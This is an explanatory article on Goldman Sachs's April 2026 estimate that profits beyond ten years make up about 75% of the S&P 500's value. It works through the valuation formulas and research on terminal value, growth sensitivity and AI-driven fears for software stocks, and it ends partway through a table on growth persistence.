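# Goldman Sachs's April 2026 warning on AI disruption and the terminal value of the S&amp;P 500

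## What Goldman Sachs reported in April 2026

In late April 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that profits more than ten years away account for about 75% of the value of the shares in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Investors call this terminal value, the part of today's price based on cash expected after a set horizon, here ten years. Reuters reported that Goldman put the percentage near a 25-year high and compared the level with earlier periods of optimism about long-term growth, including the dotcom boom of the late 1990s.

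When Goldman published its estimate, investors had been selling software firms and some other service businesses since the start of the year. They feared that artificial intelligence would let new or existing rivals take away those firms' future profits. Most of the firms were still reporting healthy earnings, but investors doubted their profits from the 2030s onward. Goldman estimated that three quarters of the market's value comes from profits in that period.

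### The market terms

The S&P 500 tracks about 500 large companies with shares listed in the United States. It weights each by market value, roughly the share price times the number of shares, so larger companies move the index more. The chip designer Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion on 27 April, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close slightly higher in cautious start*. A 1% rise in Nvidia adds about $50 billion to the combined value of the index, as much as a company worth $50 billion would add by doubling. The firms due to publish results that week made up about 44% of the index's value. A figure for the S&P 500 as a whole, such as the 75%, therefore reflects a few very large companies much more than the typical member.

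Forward P/E is the share price divided by the earnings expected over the next twelve months. A share that costs $210 and is expected to earn $10 in the coming year has a forward P/E of 21, which is about where the S&P 500 stood on 24 April. The ratio uses only one year of earnings, but the price also reflects the earnings investors expect in later years. If investors become less confident in a company's profits in the 2040s, its forward P/E falls even if next year's forecast stays the same. This fall is called a derating.

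Discounting converts future cash into present value. A payment of *C* dollars that arrives in *t* years is worth *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r*, the discount rate, is the yearly return investors require. At 8% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now, and $100 due in thirty years is worth about $10. In the podcast episode *The New AI Trades* (2026), Goldman portfolio strategist Ryan Hammond described a share as a discounted stream of future cash flows. Terminal value is the total present value of all payments after year ten. Later payments are discounted more, but they continue indefinitely and investors expect them to grow, so their total can exceed the value of the first ten years' payments.

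Equity value is the total value of a company's shares. Enterprise value adds net debt, which is debt minus cash, and so measures the whole business regardless of who financed it. The difference matters here because Goldman's 75% refers to equity value, while its estimates of the potential losses from slower growth refer to enterprise value. A company with shares worth $80 billion and net debt of $20 billion has an enterprise value of $100 billion. If that drops by 15% and net debt stays at $20 billion, the shares are worth $65 billion, almost 19% less than before.

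### Who wrote the note, and when

Hammond led the team in the bank's US portfolio strategy group that wrote the note. Portfolio strategists study the market as a whole and advise investors on which groups of shares to own, leaving the valuation of single companies to other analysts. In the February podcast, Hammond said his team's work on disruption was meant to help investors judge when to buy the falling shares, or where the selling had gone too far. In April the team also wrote for the managers of listed companies.

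Fortune (2025) reported that Hammond's group had already calculated in September 2025 that the S&P 500's valuation multiple would fall by 15% to 20% if long-term growth estimates returned to their early 2023 level. At the time, the team was worried that the AI boom might fade and lower those estimates if the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which pay for most AI data centres, slowed their spending. By February 2026 the concern had nearly reversed, and investors were asking which established businesses would lose out if AI worked well. Hammond told the podcast that the debate was now about what terminal value to assign to a company, and said "we don't know at this point". His colleague Peter Oppenheimer said in Goldman Sachs' *Are Technology Stocks Cheap Now?* (2026), which was online by 10 April, that investors had begun to question the terminal values of growth companies "for the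 first time in a generation".

Press reports gave two dates for Goldman's April note, Thursday 23 April and Monday 27 April, and the second is better supported. Reuters first reported on Tuesday 28 April that Goldman had sent the note out on "Thursday". A signed copy of that report by Siddarth S, *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets*, also gives "Thursday". Another version under the same byline, *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*, gives "Monday" and credits an additional editor, so it is probably a later correction. The financial news site GMT Eight also dates the research to 27 April in *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026).

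### The findings

Goldman has not made the full note public. Outsiders know it only through the Reuters reports, which quote it directly, and secondary summaries, of which GMT Eight's is the most detailed.

| Finding | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal value as a share of the S&P 500's equity value | about 75% | Reuters, GMT Eight |
| Loss of enterprise value if assumed long-term growth falls by one percentage point: S&P 500 | about 15% | Reuters, GMT Eight |
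| The same, high-growth shares | about 29% | Reuters, GMT Eight |
| The same, low-growth shares | about 10% | Reuters |
| S&P 500 firms that discussed financial measures more than five years ahead on recent earnings calls | 5% | Reuters, GMT Eight |
| Terminal value as a share of enterprise value | 84% for high-growth shares, 72% for the S&P 500, 59% for low-growth shares | GMT Eight |
| Difference in forward P/E that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in implied long-term growth | about 4 points | GMT Eight |
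| Weight of near-term against long-term expectations in explaining quarterly changes in valuation since 1990 | about 3 to 1 | GMT Eight |
| Fall in a basket of software shares in 2026 | 19% | GMT Eight |

The two accounts give the same numbers wherever they overlap, which is some reason to trust the figures that appear only in GMT Eight's summary. But those figures still come from a single second-hand source that seldom quotes Goldman directly.

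The entries are also different kinds of figures. Anyone with the transcripts can count how many companies talked about the distant future on their earnings calls. Terminal value can't be observed, so Goldman derived it from what GMT Eight describes as an adjusted ten-year dividend discount model, which values shares as the sum of expected payouts, each discounted to the present. The 75% therefore depends on the growth and discount rates Goldman used. The losses of 15%, 29% and 10% apply only if investors lower their long-term growth assumption by one percentage point, say from 5% a year to 4%, and Goldman gave no probability of that happening.

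The team expected the debate about AI disruption, and the accompanying uncertainty about many companies' terminal values, to last for at least several quarters. Reuters quotes the phrase "a persistent overhang until later stages of AI adoption". An overhang is a worry that holds prices down until it is resolved. The team therefore advised managements to talk more about their long-term prospects and, according to GMT Eight, said they could consider accelerated share buybacks as a sign of confidence.

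Reuters reported that the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen about 17% since January. This figure is often cited with the note but is probably not part of it, because Reuters gives it as market background without attributing it to Goldman. The explanation for the fall, that investors feared new AI tools from companies such as Anthropic, is also Reuters's own.

### A forecast of rising prices

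Software was down by about a sixth while the broad market was rising. On 27 April the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,173.91, up 4.8% for the year (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 4/27/2026*, 2026), even though the war with Iran had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. The index had gained about 13% since 30 March, its sharpest rally since April 2020.

Goldman expected the market to rise further. Two days after the date of Hammond's note, the bank published *US Stocks Are Forecast to Rise 6% in 2026* (2026), which describes the forecast by Ben Snider, its chief US equity strategist. Snider expected new records in the months ahead, and his year-end target for the S&P 500 was 7,600, 6% above the price on 24 April. The target had already appeared in the outlook that Benzinga's *Goldman's 2026 Call* covered in January, and Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs has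 a bullish message on the S&P 500* reported that Goldman was keeping it in late April.

Snider's forecast and Hammond's warning are compatible because they concern different years. Snider's target of 7,600 rested on near-term earnings. Goldman expected the index's earnings per share to rise from $275 in 2025 to $309 in 2026 and $342 in 2027. The target is about 22 times the 2027 figure, roughly the multiple the market had already reached in January, so investors only had to stay about as confident in the distant future as they were. Hammond's team estimated what would happen if they lost some of that confidence. A 15% drop from the record close would have taken the index to about 6,100, before allowing for debt, which makes the loss to shareholders somewhat larger. That drop is large compared with the expected gain of 6%, but Hammond's team was measuring exposure, and Goldman did not include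 the drop in its central forecast.

Snider estimated that AI investment would produce around 40% of the growth in the index's earnings per share in 2026, with the largest cloud companies spending $670 billion. But he also thought that uncertainty about AI had lowered valuations across much of the market, including those of the large technology firms doing the spending. He called the overall multiple of 21 close to fair because profits were near a record and interest rates were relatively low, although the multiple had been lower about 87% of the time over the previous 40 years.

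In *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026), published on 28 May, Goldman raised its year-end target to 8,000 and its forecast of 2026 earnings growth from 12% to 24%. The higher target came entirely from higher near-term profits, because Goldman left the expected multiple at about 21. It did so partly because it thought investors would stay sceptical about how long AI-related profits could last.

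The index passed Goldman's April target of 7,600 and reached a high for the year of 7,844.52, according to finanzen.at's *Schwacher Handel in New York* (2026), then fell in the autumn. On 4 December it closed at 7,301.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That close was about 2% above the price from which Goldman had measured its April forecast and 4% below the target.

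Expected earnings had grown much faster than prices in the meantime, so the multiple shrank. It was down to 19 by early autumn, as Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 at 8,700* reported, and to about 17.7 by mid-November, according to a Chinese market report, 金融界's *高盛：美股科技股抛售潮或已接近尾声 标普500未来12个月剑指8700点* (2026). A fall this large could mean that investors had become less sure of profits in the distant future, or that they thought current earnings were unusually high and bound to slow. Snider conceded in the autumn that even an average multiple may be expensive if earnings are unsustainable. Interest rates are another possible explanation. STL.News put the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5% in early December, and a higher discount rate reduces the present value of distant profits even if growth expectations stay the same.

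## How much of a share's value lies more than ten years ahead

Goldman's 75% is a terminal share, which is terminal value as a percentage of total value. Terminal value can be thought of as the price at which an investor expects to sell a share in ten years, discounted to the present, because the next owner pays for all the cash that comes later. If a share trades at $100 today and investors expect it to trade at $163 in ten years and require a return of 8% a year, that future price is worth about $75 today. The ten years of payouts make up the other $25.

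Despite its name, terminal value assumes that the company carries on. It differs from liquidation value, which is the money left for the owners after a company shuts down, sells its assets and repays its debts. Much of terminal value comes from assets the company does not own yet. In *Duration-Based Stock Valuation*, the economist Jules van Binsbergen (2020) asked why shares are such long-lived assets when company equipment such as computers wears out quickly. Part of his answer was that shareholders own both the present equipment and whatever the company later buys to replace or add to it.

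Equity duration is the average wait for a share's cash, with each payment weighted by its present value. A higher terminal share does not always mean a longer duration. A contract that made a single payment in eleven years would have a terminal share of 100% and a duration of eleven years, while a stock with a terminal share of 75% usually has a duration of more than 30 years because its payments continue for decades. Economists also use "duration" to mean how strongly a price responds to the discount rate. *Is there an Equity Duration Premium* (2022) traces this double meaning to the older theory of bonds.

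Few companies discuss their finances more than ten years ahead, so investors make their own assumptions when they estimate terminal value.

Reuters described terminal value in terms of profits, but it is safer to count payouts, meaning dividends and share buybacks. If a company earns $10 this year and spends it on a factory, shareholders receive the money later, as the factory's profits. Counting both the $10 and those profits would count the same money twice.

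### The constant-growth formula

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders *D* next year, the payout then grows at a rate *g* forever, and investors require a return of *r*. The price is the sum of the discounted payouts:

price = *D* / (1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*)^2 + *D*(1 + *g*)^2 / (1 + *r*)^3 + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*). If *g* is smaller than *r*, that multiplier is below one, the terms shrink, and the endless sum has a finite total:

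price = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Economists call this the Gordon growth formula. Dividing *D* by the price gives the payout yield, so the payout yield equals *r* − *g*.

The same formula gives the price in *N* years. By then the payout has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*N*, and so has the price. Discounting that future price to today means dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*N*. Terminal value as a fraction of today's price is therefore

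terminal share = ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*N*

With round values of 8% for *r* and 5% for *g*, the payout yield is 3% and the ten-year terminal share is (1.05 / 1.08)^10, or about 75%, which matches Goldman's figure for the S&P 500. If *g* is 4% instead, the terminal share is about 69%.

The ten-year horizon is a convention, and the percentage depends heavily on it. In the 5% growth case, 87% of the value lies beyond year five, 57% beyond year twenty and 43% beyond year thirty. No single year contributes much. In present value, next year's payout is 2.8% of the price, year ten's is 2.2% and year thirty's is 1.2%. The average wait is 36 years, or 33 by van Binsbergen's shortcut of dividing one by the payout yield. Half the value arrives within 25 years, but a small share that arrives much later raises the average.

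The terminal share depends almost entirely on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If investors require 7% and expect growth of 4%, the terminal share is again 75%. If they require 10% and expect growth of 7%, it is 76%. Knowing that the payout yield is 3% is therefore enough to work out the terminal share, without knowing what growth investors expect.

### Companies that do not grow steadily

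A company that pays nothing yet has no next payout, so the formula gives a price of zero, but the definition of terminal value still works. If investors expect the first payout in year twelve, the terminal share is 100%. The share can exceed 100% if a young company will need new money from its shareholders over the next ten years. If that money is worth $10 today and investors value the later payouts at $110, the shares are worth $100 and the terminal share is 110%. Next year still matters for a company with no payouts yet, because its sales that year may determine whether anyone still expects a payout in year twelve.

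A mine with eight years of ore left has a terminal share of zero. A mine with fifteen years of ore that pays out $10 million a year is worth about $86 million at a discount rate of 8%, and 22% of that value comes from payouts after year ten. The constant-growth formula would value the second mine at $125 million, because the formula is based on payouts that never stop.

Electric utilities usually pay out much of their profit and grow slowly. At 2.5% growth and a discount rate of 8%, a utility's terminal share is 59%. But investors tend to accept a lower return from a business this steady. If they require only 6.5%, the terminal share rises to 68%, even though expected growth is unchanged.

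The formula also works for a shrinking business. If payouts fall by 5% a year forever and investors require an 8% return, the price is about 7.7 times next year's payout, and 28% of that value still lies beyond year ten.

*Duration-Driven Returns* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2023) found the same ordering among listed US companies. Companies with high payouts and little investment delivered their cash early, as did companies whose current profits were large relative to their future profits. Companies whose share prices were high relative to their current fundamentals delivered it late.

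### Goldman's three groups

In the usual version of the dividend discount model that GMT Eight described, analysts estimate payouts for each of the first ten years, then apply something like the constant-growth formula to later years. Estimating the first ten years separately matters most for fast-growing companies, because their current growth can exceed the discount rate, and the constant-growth formula then gives no finite value. Goldman adjusted the model but has not disclosed its changes or the discount rate it used.

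The simple formula can still convert Goldman's terminal shares into more familiar quantities. Solving it for the payout yield gives (1 + *r*) × (1 − *T*^(1/10)), where *T* is the terminal share. The last two columns of the table are back-calculated from that equation with a discount rate *r* of 8% and do not come from Goldman.

| Group | Terminal share of enterprise value (Goldman) | Matching payout yield | Matching growth rate |
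|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth shares | 84% | about 1.9% | about 6.1% |
| S&P 500 | 72% | about 3.5% | about 4.5% |
| Low-growth shares | 59% | about 5.5% | about 2.5% |

A company that grew by 6.1% a year forever would probably outgrow the economy, so the high-growth group's figure is better understood as an average of faster growth now and slower growth later. More surprisingly, well over half of the low-growth group's value lies beyond year ten, even though its matching growth rate is only 2.5%, roughly what inflation alone might provide.

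Debt can account for the difference between Goldman's 72% of enterprise value and its 75% of equity value. Lenders have first claim on a company's cash, and most debt falls due before the typical dollar reaches shareholders. Van Binsbergen explains that a company's duration is a weighted average of the durations of its debt and its equity, so short-term borrowing lengthens the duration of its shares.

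A group of companies might have an enterprise value of $100, of which $72 comes from after year ten. If they have net debt of $4 and will repay all of it from the first ten years' cash, the shareholders own $96, and the $72 is 75% of that. If payments after year ten make up 30% of the debt's value, the companies need net debt of about $7 to reach 75%. Modest borrowing is therefore enough to explain the difference between the two figures, though Goldman may have reconciled them in some other way.

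### What traded dividends show

Using market prices avoids some of the assumptions behind Goldman's percentages. A dividend strip is a claim on only the dividends an index pays in one year. *On the Timing and Pricing of Dividends* (van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, 2010) recovered the prices of such claims from derivatives markets. The prices of all the strips add up to the index level, so subtracting the prices of the first ten years' strips from that level gives the terminal value without any forecasting.

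A simplified example shows how to calculate a strip price. Suppose the index stands at 100, the one-year interest rate is 4%, and investors can agree today to buy the index in one year for 102. They would need to set aside 102 / 1.04, or 98.1, today for that purchase. Buying the index now costs 1.9 more and adds only the coming year's dividends, so the market price of those dividends is 1.9.

Investors can now also trade dividend futures, contracts on the dividends of a single year. Van Binsbergen used their prices from December 2004 to December 2019 to add up the value of the early years' dividends, then compared the totals with the constant-growth formula. On average, the market's weights lay between those the formula gives for payout yields of 2% and 3%. At a discount rate of 8%, those yields put about 83% and 75% of a share's value more than ten years ahead. At its highest, the market's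 weight on early dividends was close to the 3% case. In a 2020 column for VoxEU, Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen reported that the first ten years of dividends made up about 20% of the stock market's value, which leaves about 80% for later years.

These results cast doubt on Goldman's claim that 75% is near a 25-year high. Measured by dividend prices, 75% was near the bottom of the range between 2004 and 2019. By van Binsbergen's figures, the S&P 500's dividend yield averaged 1.9% from 1996 to 2020, which implies a terminal share of 84% under the simple formula.

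The most likely explanation for Goldman's lower figure is that its model includes buybacks, which may be what "adjusted" refers to. If companies pay dividends worth 1.5% of their value each year and spend another 1.5% buying back shares, an investor who never sells receives only the dividends but owns a growing fraction of the companies as other shareholders sell. For that investor, the yield is 1.5% and the terminal share is 87%. For all shareholders together, the yield is 3%, growth is slower, and the terminal share is 75%. Van Binsbergen, who used dividends alone, notes that a valuation should hold on either basis. If Goldman did include buybacks, its 75% and the 80% from dividend prices measure different things, and a reader can compare each only with its own past values.

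Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, measured how US shares responded to the part of interest-rate changes that reflected neither growth prospects nor uncertainty. The response implied a duration, or average wait, of about 20 years, compared with 33 to 50 years from the dividend yields of recent decades. In the constant-growth formula, a duration of 20 years corresponds to a terminal share of only about 60%. They consider their duration estimate a likely lower bound because they could measure that part of interest rates only roughly, and such errors tend to make the response look weaker than it was.

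Strip prices also give reason to doubt that one discount rate suits every year. Van Binsbergen and his co-authors found that claims on near-term dividends earned higher returns than the index and had more volatile prices. Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) studied dividend futures on individual companies and found that the return in excess of what market risk would justify fell from about 8% a year on one-year claims to about 4% on four-year claims. This excess return was similar across different kinds of company. If investors do discount distant cash at a lower rate than near cash, a model with a single average rate understates how much of a share's value lies in the distant years. However, Golez and Jackwerth describe the evidence as mixed, and the data on traded dividends cover only a few decades.

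### Whether a high terminal share means optimism

A terminal share of 75% means that the gap between *r* and *g* is about three percentage points. The gap can be that small because investors expect fast growth or because they accept a low return. The formula alone therefore does not show that investors in April 2026 were optimistic, even though Goldman compared the present level with periods when investors were growing more optimistic.

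When the discount rate is low, most of an asset's value can lie more than ten years ahead even if investors expect no growth in its payments. In September 2017 Austria sold a 100-year bond at face value, with a fixed yearly interest payment of 2.1%. About 81% of the bond's value at issue lay more than ten years ahead, since 1 / 1.021^10 is 0.81. Van Binsbergen compares it with shares because its duration, 42 years, was similar to theirs.

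Low interest rates, however, are a poor explanation for a peak in 2026. Interest rates often fall because people expect the economy to grow more slowly, in which case *r* and *g* fall together and the terminal share hardly changes. Gormsen and Lazarus attribute only about 35% of the decline in US long-term real interest rates since 1990 to the kind of change that raises share valuations one for one. They also found that such changes had roughly cancelled out since 2000, partly because rates rose after 2020. A low discount rate could still explain the peak if investors now demand less extra return for the risk of holding shares.

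Reinvested profits can also raise the terminal share. In *Equity duration and predictability*, Golez and Koudijs (2021) modelled companies that can pay out or reinvest their profits, and assumed that this choice does not affect the price-to-earnings ratio. In an illustrative case of this model, a company's yearly profit is 8% of its share price, investors require an 8% return, and new projects earn 8%. Paying out 80% of profit gives a payout yield of 6.4%, growth of 1.6% and a terminal share of 54%. Paying out 40% gives a yield of 3.2%, growth of 4.8% and a terminal share of 74%. The shares cost 12.5 times earnings in both cases, and investors in the company that pays out less only have to believe that the reinvested money will earn an ordinary return.

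The two payout ratios in the example are close to the historical ones. *Equity duration* (Powell, 2025), which summarizes later work by Golez and Koudijs, reports that US companies paid out more than 80% of earnings as dividends around 1940 and pay out about 40% now. The 40% excludes buybacks, which became important only after a 1982 change in regulation, so total payouts have fallen by less.

Companies were also reinvesting heavily when Goldman published its note. Siddarth S reported that AI spending had squeezed the cash flows of the four largest cloud companies. Spending on data centres leaves less cash to pay shareholders in the near term and moves expected cash into later years. Because these companies are so large, this could raise terminal value's share of the whole index's value. The size of the effect depends on how Goldman's model treats investment.

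US share valuations have been above their historical norms for 25 to 30 years. In *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) offer another explanation that does not need optimism. They argue that a smaller share of corporate output going to workers, together with weak corporate investment, can keep earnings low relative to share prices even if expected growth and returns never change. Weak investment does not match the AI spending of 2026, so this explanation fits the long period of high valuations better than a recent rise.

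Goldman's argument also rests on how the terminal share has changed over time, and the evidence on this is more favourable to it. If ordinary features of the stock market fully explained the terminal share, it would be high in every decade and its movements would not predict returns. Li and Wang (2023), in *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, studied a closely related measure, the value of the S&P 500 divided by the price of its next year of dividends. Next year's dividends made up 0.57% of the index's value in March 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, and more than 2.2% in March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis. When more of the index's value lay in the distant future, returns over the following year tended to be lower. In tests that used only the data available at the time, the measure explained about 15% of the variation in yearly returns, while the ordinary ratio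 of price to dividends explained almost none.

Li and Wang conclude that the value of distant dividends rises mainly when investors accept lower returns, rather than because of good news about growth, since investors seem to know very little about growth more than a year ahead. Forecasts explained 73% of the variation in the coming year's earnings growth. For growth from the first year to the second, Li and Wang's best model explained 8%, and for the year after that 7%. They also allow that investors may instead misjudge long-term growth, pay too much and earn poor returns as a result, which seems to be what Goldman means by optimism.

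Return data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict low returns after a peak. Evidence from individual companies gives the second some support. Li (2025), in *Horizon Bias and Equity Term Premia around Earnings News*, compared analysts' long-term and short-term earnings forecasts to find companies whose long-term prospects looked unusually good relative to their short-term ones. Small investors, who are more prone to this kind of optimism, bid up shares with late cash flows before earnings announcements. About half of the return difference between shares with early and late cash flows then appeared around the announcements, mostly among companies with the largest gaps between the two forecasts.

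Li and Wang's measure is noisy, though. They calculate the price of next year's dividends by subtracting one large number from another, so a small error in either greatly changes the result. In the example above, an agreed price of 102.5 instead of 102 would cut the value of the dividends by a quarter. For November 2000 the measure puts next year's dividends at 0.13% of the index, although the ordinary dividend yield never fell below about 1.1% in the same data. The sample also covers only 1988 to 2019, which gives 32 separate years of returns and very few peaks.

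A terminal share near a 25-year high is therefore better evidence that stocks were expensive relative to their near-term payouts than that investors expected unusual growth. Other measures of price in April 2026 were less extreme compared with recent years. Goldman Sachs noted that the S&P 500's forward P/E was close to its five-year average. To show that growth expectations had risen, Goldman would have to estimate the discount rate separately, and an error of one percentage point in that rate would shift its estimate of expected growth by about one percentage point.

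## What a small cut in long-term growth does to prices

Goldman estimated that one percentage point less long-term growth would cut enterprise value by about 15% for the S&P 500, 29% for high-growth shares and 10% for low-growth shares. The effect is this large because the difference in growth compounds, so payouts that grow by 4% a year instead of 5% are 9% lower after ten years, 25% lower after thirty and 38% lower after fifty.

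The constant-growth formula sets a share's price at next year's payout divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, the gap is three points and the price is 33.3 times the payout. If growth drops by a fifth, to 4%, the gap widens by a third, to four points, and the price falls 25%, to 25 times the payout.

Growth in that example slows from the start. Suppose instead that payouts grow at 5% for ten years and then at 4%. The first ten years' payouts, about a quarter of the price, keep their value. Terminal value, the other three quarters, falls by about 25%, so the price falls by about 19%. The price falls as soon as investors lower their forecast, even though payouts will match the old forecast for another decade. This is how software shares could drop in early 2026 despite healthy earnings.

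Most of that loss depends on the slowdown being permanent. If growth drops to 4% in years eleven to twenty and then returns to 5%, the price falls by only about 6%.

### Whether Goldman's figures fit together

Goldman did not disclose its discount rate, but its figures imply the gap between that rate and long-term growth. Terminal value makes up 72% of the S&P 500's value, so a 15% loss for the index means that terminal value falls by about 21%. Cutting growth by one percentage point widens the gap by one point. This produces a 21% fall if the gap was originally about 3.8 points, since 3.8 divided by 4.8 is 0.79. In general, the original gap in percentage points equals the terminal share divided by the loss, minus one.

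The last three columns of the table are calculated from Goldman's figures but are not Goldman's own. The payout yields are set to match the terminal shares at a discount rate of 8%.

| Group | Loss of enterprise value (Goldman) | Terminal share (Goldman) | Fall in terminal value | Implied gap | Matching payout yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth shares | 29% | 84% | 35% | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
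| S&P 500 | 15% | 72% | 21% | 3.8 points | 3.5% |
| Low-growth shares | 10% | 59% | 17% | 4.9 points | 5.5% |

If growth is constant, the gap equals the payout yield. The two are close in all three groups, so Goldman's losses and terminal shares are consistent with each other. This also makes it less likely that GMT Eight misreported the terminal shares.

Goldman probably left its forecasts for the first ten years unchanged and cut growth only after that. If it had cut growth from the first year, a 15% loss would imply a gap of 5.7 points and a terminal share of only about 58%.

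The figures are consistent but may rest on poor assumptions. A gap of 1.9 points between the required return and long-term growth is very narrow for companies that are ten years older. If investors require 8%, the high-growth group has to grow 6.1% a year forever after year ten. If its growth slows to 4%, investors have to accept a return of 5.9%.

Reuters described the 15% as the loss for "every one percentage point" of lost growth, but each further point reduces value by less than the one before, because the gap between the discount rate and growth is already wider. With the implied gap of 3.8 points, losing two points of growth would cut the value of the S&P 500 companies by about 25%, not 30%. Each added point of growth, by contrast, raises value by more than the one before. The first would raise the companies' value by about 26% and nearly double the value of the high-growth group.

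### Lower growth and less certain growth

Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value, because an extra point of growth adds more to the price than a missing point takes away. Suppose investors who were certain of 5% growth now see equal odds of 4% and 6%. The share is worth 25 times next year's payout at 4% growth and 50 times at 6%. The average is 37.5 times, which is 12.5% more than the 33.3 times it was worth when 5% was certain, even though expected growth has not changed.

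Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this effect to argue that technology shares were not necessarily overpriced in 2000. In their introductory example, investors require a 20% return and pay 50 times the next dividend. If they know the growth rate, it must be 18% to justify that price. If growth could be anywhere within about seven percentage points of its average, an average of 13.06% is enough.

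In that example, roughly three fifths of the value comes from growth rates within one point of the discount rate, which have a probability of only about 7%. The range extends to 19.99%, almost equal to the discount rate, and there the formula gives an enormous price, even though no company can grow that fast forever.

Pástor and Veronesi therefore built a fuller model in which unusually high profits cannot last. Profitability drifts back towards normal over decades, and competition can suddenly wipe out the value of all future above-normal profits. Uncertainty still raises share prices in this model. They calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be to justify technology share prices on 10 March 2000, when the Nasdaq index peaked. They found the required uncertainty high but plausible, because it would also produce price swings close to those that occurred.

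The effect is strongest when discount rates are low, because more of a company's value then comes from distant earnings, which are the most affected by uncertainty about growth. If investors required a 10% return instead of 8%, equal odds of 4% and 6% growth would raise the share's value by about 4% rather than 12.5%. So when terminal value makes up more of a share's price, a cut in expected growth lowers the price more, and uncertainty about growth raises it more.

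Goldman's sensitivities cover only a cut in expected growth. AI could also widen the range of outcomes, which can cancel the effect of the cut on prices. If investors go from being certain of 5% growth to seeing equal odds of 2% and 6%, expected growth falls by one point, to 4%. But the average value is still 33.3 times next year's payout, so the price does not change.

That only works if the company has a real chance of doing better than before. Suppose AI either leaves a software firm's growth at 5% or cuts it to 3%, with equal odds. Expected growth is again 4%, but the share is now worth 26.7 times the payout, a fall of 20%. For an established firm that expects little benefit from AI, the added uncertainty is mostly a risk of slower growth, so the formula gives a price fall close to that of the simple calculation.

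Goldman expected uncertainty to hold down share prices until the later stages of AI adoption, so prices could recover as the uncertainty eased. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), by contrast, concluded from Pástor and Veronesi's work that the valuation multiples of AI-linked stocks will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Both could be right, since Goldman was writing about firms that AI might displace and the column was about firms that might profit from it.

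### The return investors want for bearing the risk

These examples all hold the discount rate at 8%, but investors who dislike uncertainty may demand a higher return. With equal odds of 4% and 6% growth, raising the required return from 8% to 8.3% undoes the gain and brings the price back to 33.3 times next year's payout. At 8.5%, the share is worth about 7% less than when growth was certain.

Whether the required return rises depends on how widely the risk spreads. An investor who owns many software firms is not much affected if one takes customers from another, because the gain offsets the loss. Under standard theory, investors earn no extra return for risks they can avoid in this way, but they do require one for a risk that hits most companies together, because owning more companies does not remove it.

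Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argued that the risk from a successful technology spreads from a few firms to the whole economy. At first, its failure would hardly affect anyone beyond the few small firms that use it. As adoption across the economy becomes likely, everyone's wealth starts to depend on how productive the technology turns out to be. Investors then demand higher returns, and share prices fall in both new and established industries, but further in the new ones. In their model, this can happen while the news about the technology is good.

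Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the late price fall depended on a simplification, which was that the economy had to accept or reject the technology on one fixed date. Close to that date, a little good news could turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, and the required return jumped. When adoption could happen at any time, the required return rose gradually and good news about profits outweighed that rise throughout, so the new industry's share prices kept rising.

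They also looked at companies held by five AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025, when AI adoption was spreading quickly. Prices and profitability rose together, with no sign of good news pushing prices down. They admit that nobody can precisely measure the probability of economy-wide adoption. Their results concern shares in the new technology itself, and the data end before the 2026 fall in software shares. A gradual rise in the required return could still have hurt established firms that had no good profit news to offset it.

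Tests of the claim that uncertainty raises share values have given mixed results. Cremers and Yan (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations*, studied US companies from 1994 to 2006 and confirmed that younger firms, whose prospects investors know less about, had higher share prices relative to their book value. But companies whose earnings analysts disagreed about more had clearly lower share valuations. They point out that some investors who cannot judge the odds may plan for the worst case and so pay less for an uncertain company.

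They also tested the claim on bonds. A lender gets no more than the agreed payments if a company becomes the next Google, but loses money if it fails, so uncertainty should lower bond prices. Younger firms' bonds were, if anything, priced higher. Either a company's age is a poor measure of uncertainty or the theory is incomplete. In their reply, *Uncertainty and Valuations*, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) rejected the bond test as a check on their theory but agreed that economists need better measures of uncertainty.

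The evidence is too weak to say how much uncertainty about AI has raised or lowered share prices overall. But a share price can fall without investors expecting less growth, because a higher required return also widens the gap between the required return and the growth rate.

### How long fast growth lasts

A permanent one-percentage-point change in growth is large for the whole index, though small for a single company. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, measured the growth of US listed companies from 1951 to 1998. After subtracting inflation and dividends, they found that the typical company's earnings per share grew by about 3.5% a year over ten years, almost the same as the economy's 3.4%. They found it hard to see how total profits could grow much faster than the economy for long. The same reasoning limits how far profits can fall behind,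 because if they grew one point more slowly than the economy forever, their share of national income would shrink by about a quarter in thirty years and keep shrinking.

Individual companies varied far more. Even among large firms, earnings shrank over ten years for the slowest-growing tenth and grew by more than 16% a year for the fastest-growing tenth. These rates include reinvested dividends, so they are somewhat higher than usual measures of earnings growth.

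The harder problem for investors is predicting which companies will grow fast. Chan and colleagues counted how many companies beat each year's median growth several years in a row. If past growth did not help predict future growth, half would beat the median in the first year, a quarter would do so two years in a row, and so on, as with coin tosses.

| Companies above the median every year | Sales growth | Earnings growth | Expected by chance |
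|---|---|---|---|
| For five years | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
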